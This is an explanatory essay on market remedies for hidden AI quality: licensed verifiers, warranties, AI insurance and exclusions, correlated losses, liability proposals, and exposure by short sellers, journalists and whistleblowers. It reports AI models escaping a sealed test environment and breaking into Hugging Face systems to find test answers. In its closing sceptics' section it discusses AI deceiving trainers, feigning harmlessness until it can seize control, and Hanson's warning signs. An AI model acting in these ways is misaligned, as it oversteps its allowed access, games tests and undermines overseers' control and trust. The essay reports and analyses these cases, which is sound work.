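In Congress, two representatives published a draft bill in June that would have a federal centre license IVOs, and in July Fathom (2026) welcomed the introduction of another verification bill, the FRONTIER Act.

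The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 813* (2026), describes the June version of California's bill, which would have created a commission to publish two standards, one for systems that merely complied with the law and an advanced one for systems that did substantially better. The commission would also have considered whether a system needed monitoring and reassessment after release. The final law contains neither the commission nor the advanced standard. A buyer who sees that a California-approved IVO has assessed a product will therefore know that the assessor is competent and independent, but not that the product met any particular level of safety.

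It is also unclear how many companies will volunteer. Panellists at a Fathom workshop in February 2026 said that industry demand for independent assurance was not yet strong. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* attributes this largely to a lack of visibility.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Sellers in other industries already choose who inspects them. Dranove and Jin mention that garages doing smog checks may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. Bond issuers also choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and many people blamed those agencies for giving overly generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

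Shopping among certifiers can distort results even if every certifier is honest. Suppose a bad agent has a 20% chance of passing any one certifier's test by luck. A vendor that tries three independent certifiers and reports only the passes has a 49% chance of getting a seal, and one that tries five has a 67% chance. In the accountancy example with the $3 fee, buyers could tolerate a pass rate of up to 39% for bad agents, so the test is good enough if the vendor tries one certifier but not if it tries three.

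Fathom expects competition between IVOs to lead each to develop better tests. This could happen if buyers compare the verifiers and care which one a vendor used. If only vendors choose, competition could just as easily reward leniency. Buyers also can't count on a certifier's concern for its reputation to keep it honest. Dranove and Jin cite a model in which certifiers are accurate until people trust them and then exploit that trust, and another in which reputation disciplines rating agencies only if a large share of their income comes from rating simple assets. AI agents are not simple to rate, and it may take years to tell whether a wrong rating was an honest mistake or a favour to the vendor.

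The laws and proposals include some safeguards. Under SB 813, an IVO cannot accept a fee that depends on its verdict, and the state must have procedures for suspending one that misrepresents its findings or has a serious conflict of interest. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules, which the committee's analysis quotes, would require evaluators with no financial stake in the developer and leave them largely free to publish their criticisms. OpenAI's proposal would let developers hire their own auditors, and Fathom considers this the weakest version. In AIUC's scheme the vendor chooses the auditor, but AIUC runs the technical tests, so a vendor cannot seek easier tests without leaving the scheme.

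Two further safeguards would address the problem more directly. Some motor vehicle departments anonymously send cars to smog inspectors to see whether the inspectors are honest. A state could likewise submit an agent with known faults to each IVO and suspend any that approved it. It could also require verifiers to report every failure, so that a vendor's earlier failed attempts would be known. SB 813 requires neither safeguard. The annual report it requires from each IVO covers methods, funding and governance, but not how many systems the IVO examined or rejected.

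## The case from warranties and insurance

A seller that offers a warranty has to pay when its product fails, whereas a certifier that approves a bad AI system risks its reputation. Buyers can learn something about a product from the seller's willingness to offer a warranty, even if they never test it. Insurers can back warranties that sellers could not otherwise afford to honor, and they have a reason to look for faults before they agree to cover failures.

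### Why a bad seller would not copy the promise

Economists Michael Spence and Sanford Grossman worked out how warranties can reveal quality in papers from 1977 and 1981. Suppose a failure costs the buyer $1,000 and occurs in 1% of a good seller's sales and 5% of a bad seller's. A promise to cover the whole loss then costs the good seller $10 per sale and the bad seller $50. If the warranty raises the price by $30, the good seller gains $20 per sale by offering it and the bad seller would lose $20. Only the good seller offers it, so buyers can tell the two apart without a test or a certifier.

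A warranty also reduces moral hazard. If the good seller lets its failure rate slip to 5% after the sale, it pays out $40 more per customer, so it gains only if the lower quality saves more than that. In Klein and Leffler's model, sellers stay honest only when the price is far enough above cost. A full warranty works even at a price that barely covers cost, but it needs a court or some other body to enforce it, and their model assumes no such enforcement.

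The accountancy firm could ask its vendor to pay $50 for every false answer. The guesser gives 90 false answers a month and the abstainer 10, so if the firm could prove them all, the warranty would cost the guesser's vendor $4,500 a month and the abstainer's vendor $500. The guesser's vendor makes $200 a month from the firm's forty staff if the firm knows what it is buying, and $1,200 if the product passes for an abstainer. It will therefore offer the warranty too, unless claims would exceed $1,000 a month, which would require the firm to prove more than 20 of the 90 false answers, or about 22%.

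The vendor could make up for poor detection by promising more per failure. If the firm can prove only one false answer in ten, a payment of about $112 would be enough to keep the guesser's vendor from copying the promise. But a payment much larger than the harm gives the firm a reason to provoke false answers.

### Misuse, missing proof and empty promises

Even buyers who don't cheat affect how often a product fails. The accountancy staff might leave out half the facts of a client's case, or stop reviewing answers because the vendor will pay for mistakes. Vendors protect themselves by limiting a warranty to proper use, which is harder to define for an assistant that answers any question than for a washing machine. The firm and the vendor could argue about whether a bad question caused a bad answer.

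A warranty gives an AI vendor reason to fix the faults that customers can prove, but much less reason to fix others, because the vendor pays nothing for a fault that nobody can prove. If an AI system invents a tax rule and no inspector disputes it, the firm that relied on the rule never makes a claim. A slight tendency to recommend the vendor's other products is hard to prove because it doesn't show up in any single answer.

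The promise is also worth little if the seller can't pay. Suppose a bad seller makes 1,000 sales, charges $30 extra for the warranty and keeps only $20,000 in the company. It will owe about $50,000 for 50 failures but can pay only $20,000, or $20 per sale. The warranty now earns it $10 per sale instead of losing it $20, so it makes the same promise as the good seller.

### What AI developers promise in late 2026

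Developers of leading models promise their business customers very little about performance. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business contract caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. Such contracts typically contain no performance warranty. At $40 per user a month, the accountancy firm could recover at most $19,200, however much a false answer cost its clients.

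Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, meaning they cover the cost if someone sues. This fits the theory fairly well, because a developer knows what it trained on, its customers cannot check, and a lawsuit makes the failure easy to prove. But a buyer can't use the indemnity to choose between the four companies, since they all offer one. According to CSIS, the indemnity does not cover injury, discrimination, defamation or harm from an AI system acting on its own, so the twelve-month cap still applies to those.

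In Spence's and Grossman's theory, buyers should suspect low quality when a seller offers no warranty. When no leading developer offers one, buyers can't conclude much about any particular model. The developers may fear that their models will fail often, but they also don't know what customers will use them for, and large customers have few other suppliers.

Performance guarantees for AI come mainly from insurers. Munich Re has sold aiSure cover since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the insurer pays if the AI system misses it. Armilla AI sells cover of up to $25 million for hallucinations and poor performance, and AIUC writes policies of up to $50 million. With such a policy, an AI vendor can offer guarantees that it could not afford to honor by itself.

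### Insurers as private testers

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Cristian Trout makes the fullest case that insurers could do more than pay claims. Trout is a researcher at AIUC but finished the research before he joined the company. He points out that insurers profit when their customers have fewer accidents, so they have reason to inspect customers, set safety conditions and charge careful ones less. They can also refuse to cover a bad risk.

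An insurer can also afford tests that no single customer would pay for. If 500 accountancy firms buy cover for the same assistant from one insurer, a $50,000 test costs $100 per firm, and the insurer keeps the savings from any fault it finds. In Trout's fire insurance example, a homeowner who makes her house fireproof also protects her neighbours, who pay her nothing, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the protection of every house. Car insurers paid for crash-test ratings for similar reasons.

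Insurers may be able to estimate a risk even without past accidents to study. Trout reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved roughly right. The government's estimate at the time was one in 20,000. AI systems should be easier to study than reactors in one respect, because testers can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails.

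AIUC is trying to put this into practice. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of the testing organisation METR, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC insures only agents that hold its AIUC-1 certificate, so it has a stronger motive than TRUSTe had to test accurately, though only for faults that lead to claims.

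Trout's own analysis is less encouraging for ordinary AI buyers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers have limited scope to improve safety when a product's customers are the victims, because liability and market forces already operate there. Trout sees more scope in rare disasters that hurt outsiders. He does expect insurers to help sellers prove their quality, through warranties and certificates backed by the insurer's money.

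### What cyber insurers did

Insurance against hacking is the nearest precedent, and it did not work well as a form of inspection. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University studied its record in 2025. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on making customers more secure. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to fund the criminals.

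Trout concedes that after some attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. This made a lawsuit less likely to succeed but also made a second attack harder to prevent. But he argues that cyber insurers have improved, because they now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

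He also argues that insurers can do some good with crude pricing. If premiums rise with a company's size and how much it uses AI, the company has a reason to use less AI where the risk is high. But a premium based only on size would be the same for the guesser's vendor and the abstainer's, so it would not reward the better product. Cyber insurance has been profitable with this sort of pricing, so insurers can do well without learning which customers are careful.

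### The retreat from generative AI

Most business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from several insurers and AI developers, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies. Insurers have collected no premium for this exposure.

Many insurers are now preparing to exclude losses from generative AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording for American liability policies, made three optional exclusions available. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. Another applies only to advertising injury, and the third only to injury and damage from products and completed work (Insurance Journal, 2026).

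Even a slight connection to AI can put cover at risk. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job and could lose cover for a later claim involving that estimate. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the accountancy firm held such a policy, a client could jeopardise the firm's cover just by alleging that AI was involved.

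Filings are easier to count than customers who have lost cover. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, is therefore misleading, because the figure is a count of filings with state regulators, not policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG had all filed exclusions by April, but AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July a vice president at Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms.

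Estimates of the share of requests that regulators have approved also differ. CSIS cites an April news report that put it at more than 80%. The Big "I", an association of insurance agents, reports an approval rate of just over 41% for January to April in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1%, so many requests were probably still pending.

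CSIS thinks insurers are retreating mainly because they cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether their safeguards exist. This is adverse selection again, with the insurer in the position of Akerlof's car buyer. Customers with the riskiest systems are the most eager to buy cover, and an insurer that can't identify them must charge everyone more or withdraw. A blanket exclusion treats systems that guess and systems that abstain alike, so it gives vendors no reason to improve.

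In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, cited by CSIS, more than 90% wanted cover against AI risks and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They expect a separate market for AI cover to emerge once other policies exclude it, as happened with hacking, although cyber insurance took about twenty years to develop.

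### Ten thousand claims from one fault

AI failures can also affect many customers at once, and better information would not remove this obstacle. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, it will receive about 100 claims a year, and almost always between 70 and 130. It can charge $13,000 per policy and collect $130 million, enough to pay the claims in nearly every year.

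Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same model and that only a fault in the model can cause a claim. There is a 1% chance each year of 10,000 claims and a 99% chance of none. The average is still 100 claims a year, so a fair premium would be the same. But in a bad year the insurer owes $10 billion, which is about 77 years of premiums. It would probably go bankrupt and leave most of its customers unpaid.

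Even a small shared risk can cause trouble. If nine tenths of the risk came from independent failures and one tenth from the model, the insurer would still have a one in a thousand chance each year of owing about $10 billion. Insurers usually pass their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but this only helps if the reinsurers' other customers don't depend on the same model.

Shared faults can also arise within one company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

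This helps explain why so little cover is available. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle one copyright case, and CSIS says the money is coming from the company's own funds.

CSIS makes four proposals. The first is a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report ordinary failures anonymously and would have to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. State and federal officials would review how broad the exclusions should be, and governments would license independent verifiers to check AI systems for insurers. Congress would also prepare a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the one that has covered American nuclear power since 1957. Companies would pay the first losses, the industry would jointly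 pay the next layer, and the government would cover the rest.

Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, paid for the paper, so the paper's support for them is unsurprising. The incident database has broader backing, since Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard reporting. The nuclear model would need substantial adaptation, because reactors are in known locations and an accident at one damages one area, whereas a fault in a language model could appear in thousands of unrelated businesses.

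### Developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A developer has too little reason to be careful if an accident could cost more than the company owns. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The average harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its own average loss is $10 million a year. A safety measure that costs $50 million and halves the risk would reduce the average harm by $250 million a year but save the developer only $5 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

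Suppose the law then requires the developer to carry $20 billion of insurance, at a fair premium of $200 million a year. The same measure now cuts the premium by $100 million, twice its cost, provided the insurer can tell that it works. The developer would not choose to buy this much insurance, since most of it would protect other people.

Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves, so he expects compulsory insurance to correct this problem mainly among smaller developers. He still favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, because he thinks overconfidence and the race for market share also make developers careless. He would bar them from meeting it through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its own parent, because a captive is not an independent check. He prefers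 a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies own jointly, because each would then have a financial reason to watch the others, as nuclear operators do.

No insurer could pay for the worst disasters. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the developer would go bankrupt and most victims would get nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent. He wants courts to award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

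Hanson had a similar idea in *Foom Liability*, a blog post on the scenario in which an AI system improves itself rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He expects many near misses for every such disaster, such as an AI system that tries to hide its plans and fails. He would make AI owners liable for certain harms even if they had been careful, require them to carry insurance, and set the damages *D* by a formula:

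D = (M + H) × F^N

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers would choose. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, was negligently monitored, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

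Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2, and an AI system causes $100,000 of harm. The owner pays $1.1 million if none of the signs are present, $17.6 million if four are, and about $282 million if all eight are. An insurer that might have to pay these sums would have good reason to check for deception and poor monitoring before selling a policy.

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to CSIS, the models escaped a sealed environment to look for the test's answers and touched no customer data. If a court counted three of Hanson's signs and the harm was small, OpenAI would owe about $8 million under the numbers above, a very small sum for the company. With *F* at 5 it would owe about $125 million. Hanson leaves the choice of *M* and *F* open, though it greatly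 affects the amount owed.

His proposal also depends on near misses being reasonably common and having the same causes as the disasters. If a developer expects few small accidents before a very large one, the formula gives it little reason to change. The developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely.

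## The case from short sellers, journalists and whistleblowers

Testers, certifiers and insurers mostly see what a developer agrees to show them, but short sellers, journalists and whistleblowers don't need its consent. If an AI vendor measured how often its assistant invents tax rules and hid the result, an accountancy firm using the assistant could not demand to see it, but an engineer who ran the test could give it to a reporter.

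### What each of them gains and can see

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and buys them back later to return to the lender. Suppose she borrows a million shares, sells them at $50 each and publishes evidence that the company's main product does not work. Before fees, she makes $10 million if the price drops to $40 and loses $10 million if it rises to $60. This gives her a strong reason to find and spread bad news, and some reason to exaggerate it. She can read public filings, interview former employees, and buy the product and test it, but she can't see the company's internal results.

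A journalist who exposes a hidden flaw gains readers and perhaps a better job. Journalists depend heavily on sources, to whom they can offer anonymity. An insider, such as an engineer at an AI developer, may already have the test results and the messages in which managers discussed them. Insiders come forward out of conscience, for a reward, or to avoid legal blame for something they took part in, and they risk their careers by doing so.

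### Who exposed large American frauds

The best evidence on who exposes corporate fraud comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that courts dismissed or that looked frivolous. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to identify whose actions first led to the exposure. The companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so these are alleged frauds.

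The company's own governance exposed the problem in 64 of the 216 cases, according to a summary in Business Ethics (2010). The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Where their information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Their own work inside the company |
| Short sellers | 15% | Public information and their own research |
| Financial analysts | 14% | Following the company for investors |
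| Journalists | 13% | Sources, leaks and public records |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Routine supervision |
| Auditors | 10% | The company's books |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices share trading | 7% | Filings and investigations |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11% | Various |

The short sellers' share is the least certain. They have no reason to reveal themselves, so Dyck and colleagues looked for unusually large short positions before each fraud came out. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou provided better evidence in a 2010 study of companies that had misstated their accounts. Short positions in those companies rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misstatement, and rose more when the misconduct was worse. Misconduct was also discovered sooner when short selling was heavier. This could mean that short sellers helped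 expose the companies, or that they bet most heavily on those closest to being caught.

Employees mattered because they learn about a fraud with little or no effort, while an outsider has to search for it. Rewards also made a large difference. American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and the government pays for much of the country's healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million each.

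Among employee whistleblowers, 45% stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Journalists fared better, since those who broke a fraud story were more likely than their colleagues to move to a better job.

Journalists also focused on the largest cases. Their share rises from 13% to 24% when cases are weighted by the size of fines and settlements. This should help with frontier developers, which are among the best-known companies.

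All these figures cover only frauds that were detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and its former clients then came under extra scrutiny. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any additional frauds found among them indicate how many are missed elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues conclude that only one fraud in three comes out in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year. The true detection rate may be even lower, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

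Repeat business would protect buyers much less if cheating sellers had only a one-in-three chance of being exposed. In the earlier example, with unit costs of $10 and $6, a price of $10.44 was enough to keep a seller honest because buyers always found out about cheating. If a third of cheats lose all their customers after one period and the others are never caught, the minimum price needed rises to about $19.33.

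The rate for AI could be higher or lower. Accounting fraud leaves records, and accountants broadly agree on what correct accounts look like. There is no similar agreement on how often an AI assistant can invent answers before its developer should disclose a problem.

### Betting against an AI developer

Until 2026 an investor could not directly short a company whose main business was training frontier models. Google and Meta had listed shares, but shorting either is mostly a bet against its advertising business. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, so a short seller who thinks badly of xAI's Grok models must also bet against SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

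OpenAI is still private, so no one can sell its shares short on an exchange. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman said in September that the listing would not happen in 2026. He called this "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

Three days after Anthropic listed, *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (Leverage Shares by Themes, 2026) described how investors can bet against it through short sales, put options (which give the right to sell at a fixed price) and funds that gain when the shares fall. Leverage Shares by Themes sells such funds, so the guide was also an advertisement. Short positions have grown, according to *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*.

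Much of the case against Anthropic's shares has little to do with its models. After a company lists, its insiders usually have to wait before they can sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that billions of these locked-up shares could push the price down when they reach the market. A short seller can profit from such a fall without learning anything about Claude.

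The size of a frontier developer also makes it hard to profit from exposing a single fault. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30 on their second day of trading, about $23 below their first trade the day before. If a short seller proved that Claude invents tax rules, and investors decided that this would cost the company 1% of its future profits, the price should fall by about 88 cents. The short seller could be right about Claude and still lose money because of ordinary swings in the price. Short sellers are better placed to expose a small listed company whose value depends on one claim about its AI.

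General warnings from insiders do not seem to deter investors either. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said in a public post that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ten weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history. Investors had heard such warnings before, and Coxon's post did not reveal a specific fault that would cost the company sales.

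### Two exaggerated claims

Journalists and regulators have exposed some companies that overstated what their AI could do. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Drawing on the company's own filings, Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that off-site workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its system removed the need for human order-takers.

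Evolv Technologies sold scanners that it said used AI to spot weapons at the doors of schools and stadiums. In May 2023 the BBC reported that the scanners missed knives. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims. The agency said a student had carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner into a New York school and stabbed another student. Evolv settled the case and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

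The Evolv case is closer to the accountancy firm's problem, because a school cannot tell how many weapons a scanner misses. But a missed knife is easy to recognise once somebody uses it, and Presto's remote workers knew that they were taking the orders themselves. In both cases some people outside management could see that the claim was false. That is less likely when an assistant invents a tax rule that nobody disputes.

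### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), an internal investigation found that they had mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have reached an outside AI safety organisation.

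The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI said on 9 October that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no more detail. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing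 material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. A company can have good reasons to keep some information from an evaluator, but it can also enforce its rules most strictly against people who embarrass it.

The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. The researchers fear that the company's communications about their dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Suppose 50 people know about a concealed flaw and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64%, but it would fall to about 39% if the dismissals made each of them half as likely to speak. Evaluators would also learn less, since they rely on staff who feel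 free to answer their questions. METR, one of the assessors OpenAI has since invited in, will soon talk to the researchers' former colleagues.

### Protection and rewards for insiders

Companies can also keep insiders quiet by contract. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed those clauses after the coverage.

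California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks at frontier AI developers. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. A catastrophe here broadly means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

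SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out much of what an AI buyer would want to know. An engineer who revealed that an assistant invents tax rules would probably not be protected, because false tax advice is not a catastrophe. The law also does not list journalists or outside evaluators as permitted recipients, so an employee who took a concern to METR could not count on protection.

The European Union's AI Act relies on a broader 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers reports of breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive protects contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect workers who report security weaknesses, legal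 violations or serious dangers to public safety that involve AI, and let them seek reinstatement and double back pay.

None of these measures pays whistleblowers a reward. A bill sponsored by New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin would give people who report AI-related violations a share of the resulting fines, according to Beinsure's *NYC lawmakers proposes AI whistleblower rewards and developer liability* (2026).

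The fraud study suggests that rewards work better than protection. Congress strengthened protection for corporate whistleblowers after Enron, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more frauds as a result. By contrast, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. But a reward only helps if it compensates people for what they risk. SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation. If New York's fines were similar, even a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, which is less than many researchers at frontier developers earn in a year.

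### Press coverage as a check on developers

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates populations of developers and users to test whether news coverage alone could make developers supply safe products. Each developer makes either safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow the advice of a news outlet. Strategies with higher payoffs spread as others copy them.

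In the main version, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.1. A careful outlet judges developers correctly 90% of the time and costs its readers 0.1. A careless outlet is free but is right only half the time.

Safety can pay because readers of the careful outlet adopt 90% of safe products and only 10% of unsafe ones. A safe developer earns 0.26 from each such reader (0.36 minus the 0.1 cost of safety), and an unsafe one earns 0.04. Other users treat the two developers alike, so the safe developer earns 0.1 less from each of them. Safety therefore pays if more than about 31% of users follow the careful outlet. If that outlet were right only 60% of the time, safety would not pay even if everybody read it.

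When careful reporting works, it tends to remove users' reason to read it. Once nearly all products are safe, a user who adopts everything earns almost 0.4, while one who reads the careful outlet earns about 0.26, because the outlet costs money and sometimes wrongly condemns a good product. Users stop reading, unsafe developers move in to exploit them, and careful reporting becomes worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find that this cycle can continue indefinitely.

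Cooperation can also fail to start. Of more than a million starting mixtures of strategies tested, 38.6% ended with only unsafe developers and users who adopted nothing. Cooperation also broke down when careful reporting or safe development cost too much. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, where individuals occasionally tried a new strategy at random, the market could recover from that state.

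The model does not account for biased outlets or for people reading more than one outlet, and it covers only harm to users. For hidden AI quality, its most generous assumption is that a careful outlet can find out whether a product is safe by paying for an investigation. If even the developer does not know about a fault, leaks and interviews will not reveal it, and careful reporting may be little better than a coin toss.

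### Flaws that nobody inside knows about

Insiders can expose a flaw that the company conceals, but only if someone has tested for it. In the earlier example, 50 people with a 2% chance each of speaking gave a 64% chance of exposure. If only five people know, the chance is about 10%, and if nobody has run the test, the chance is zero. A developer that worries about leaks can therefore protect itself by telling fewer employees what its tests find, or by testing less. Stronger protection for whistleblowers could encourage this, as compulsory disclosure can.

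An insider can still reveal that a company did not test for a danger. Staff who planned a safety test will know if managers cancelled it to meet a launch date. They cannot say what the test would have found, but customers who learn of the cancellation could at least ask for the test before relying on the product. Such reports are less dramatic than a leaked document showing a known danger, so journalists may find them harder to turn into a story.

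Short sellers have a clearer reason than journalists or whistleblowers to look for faults that the company has missed. They can pay experts to test the product, bet against the company's shares and then publish the results. This works only if the company's shares are listed, so short sellers cannot profit this way from finding a fault in OpenAI's models. The fault must also be large enough to move the share price. A model's tendency to invent tax rules could matter a great deal to a small accountancy firm but hardly at all to Anthropic's shareholders.

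## The sceptics' case: appearance, races and harm to outsiders

Sceptics can accept most of the evidence for market remedies and still expect the market to fail on AI safety. Better information about sellers helps only under three conditions, all of which sceptics doubt: buyers reward the quality that matters, sellers care enough about losing those buyers, and the people who get hurt are the buyers.

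### Buyers reward what looks safe

A 2023 essay addressed to people racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person) urged them to invest far more in alignment, even if they only wanted to win. Its author expected society to ignore AI and then react suddenly, as it did to covid in early 2020, and thought governments would hardly let a company release a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Current alignment methods rely on people checking what a model does, and the author argued that they would fail once models wrote code too long and complicated for anyone to follow. The author concluded that a company might be able to sell its system only if it could prove it safe.

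A sceptic replied that commercial pressure makes companies ensure that a system *appears* to do what users want, but not necessarily that it really does, or that it will keep doing so when it is much more powerful. The sceptic expected companies to work hard to prevent embarrassments like Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange behaviour had recently made front-page news. But the training that stops a chatbot from embarrassing its maker may do nothing to stop a system from deceiving its trainers. Companies could fix every fault that hurts sales and wrongly conclude that their systems were safe.

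A third participant pointed out that the essay relied on governments, journalists and industry standards as well as customers, and that these might use tests that are harder to fool. The disagreement is therefore partly about how soon governments will recognise the danger.

In a later online exchange, an optimist argued that frightening AI systems are usually bad products, because they are hard to understand and steer, and even a 1% chance of severe failure would put customers off. A sceptic gave three answers:

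- A system that is dangerous and clever enough will act harmless, just as people planning a coup stay obedient until they can act irreversibly.
- An openly dangerous system could still make money. If it cares only about a reward that people control, they can pay it to work, at least until it is powerful enough to seize the reward.
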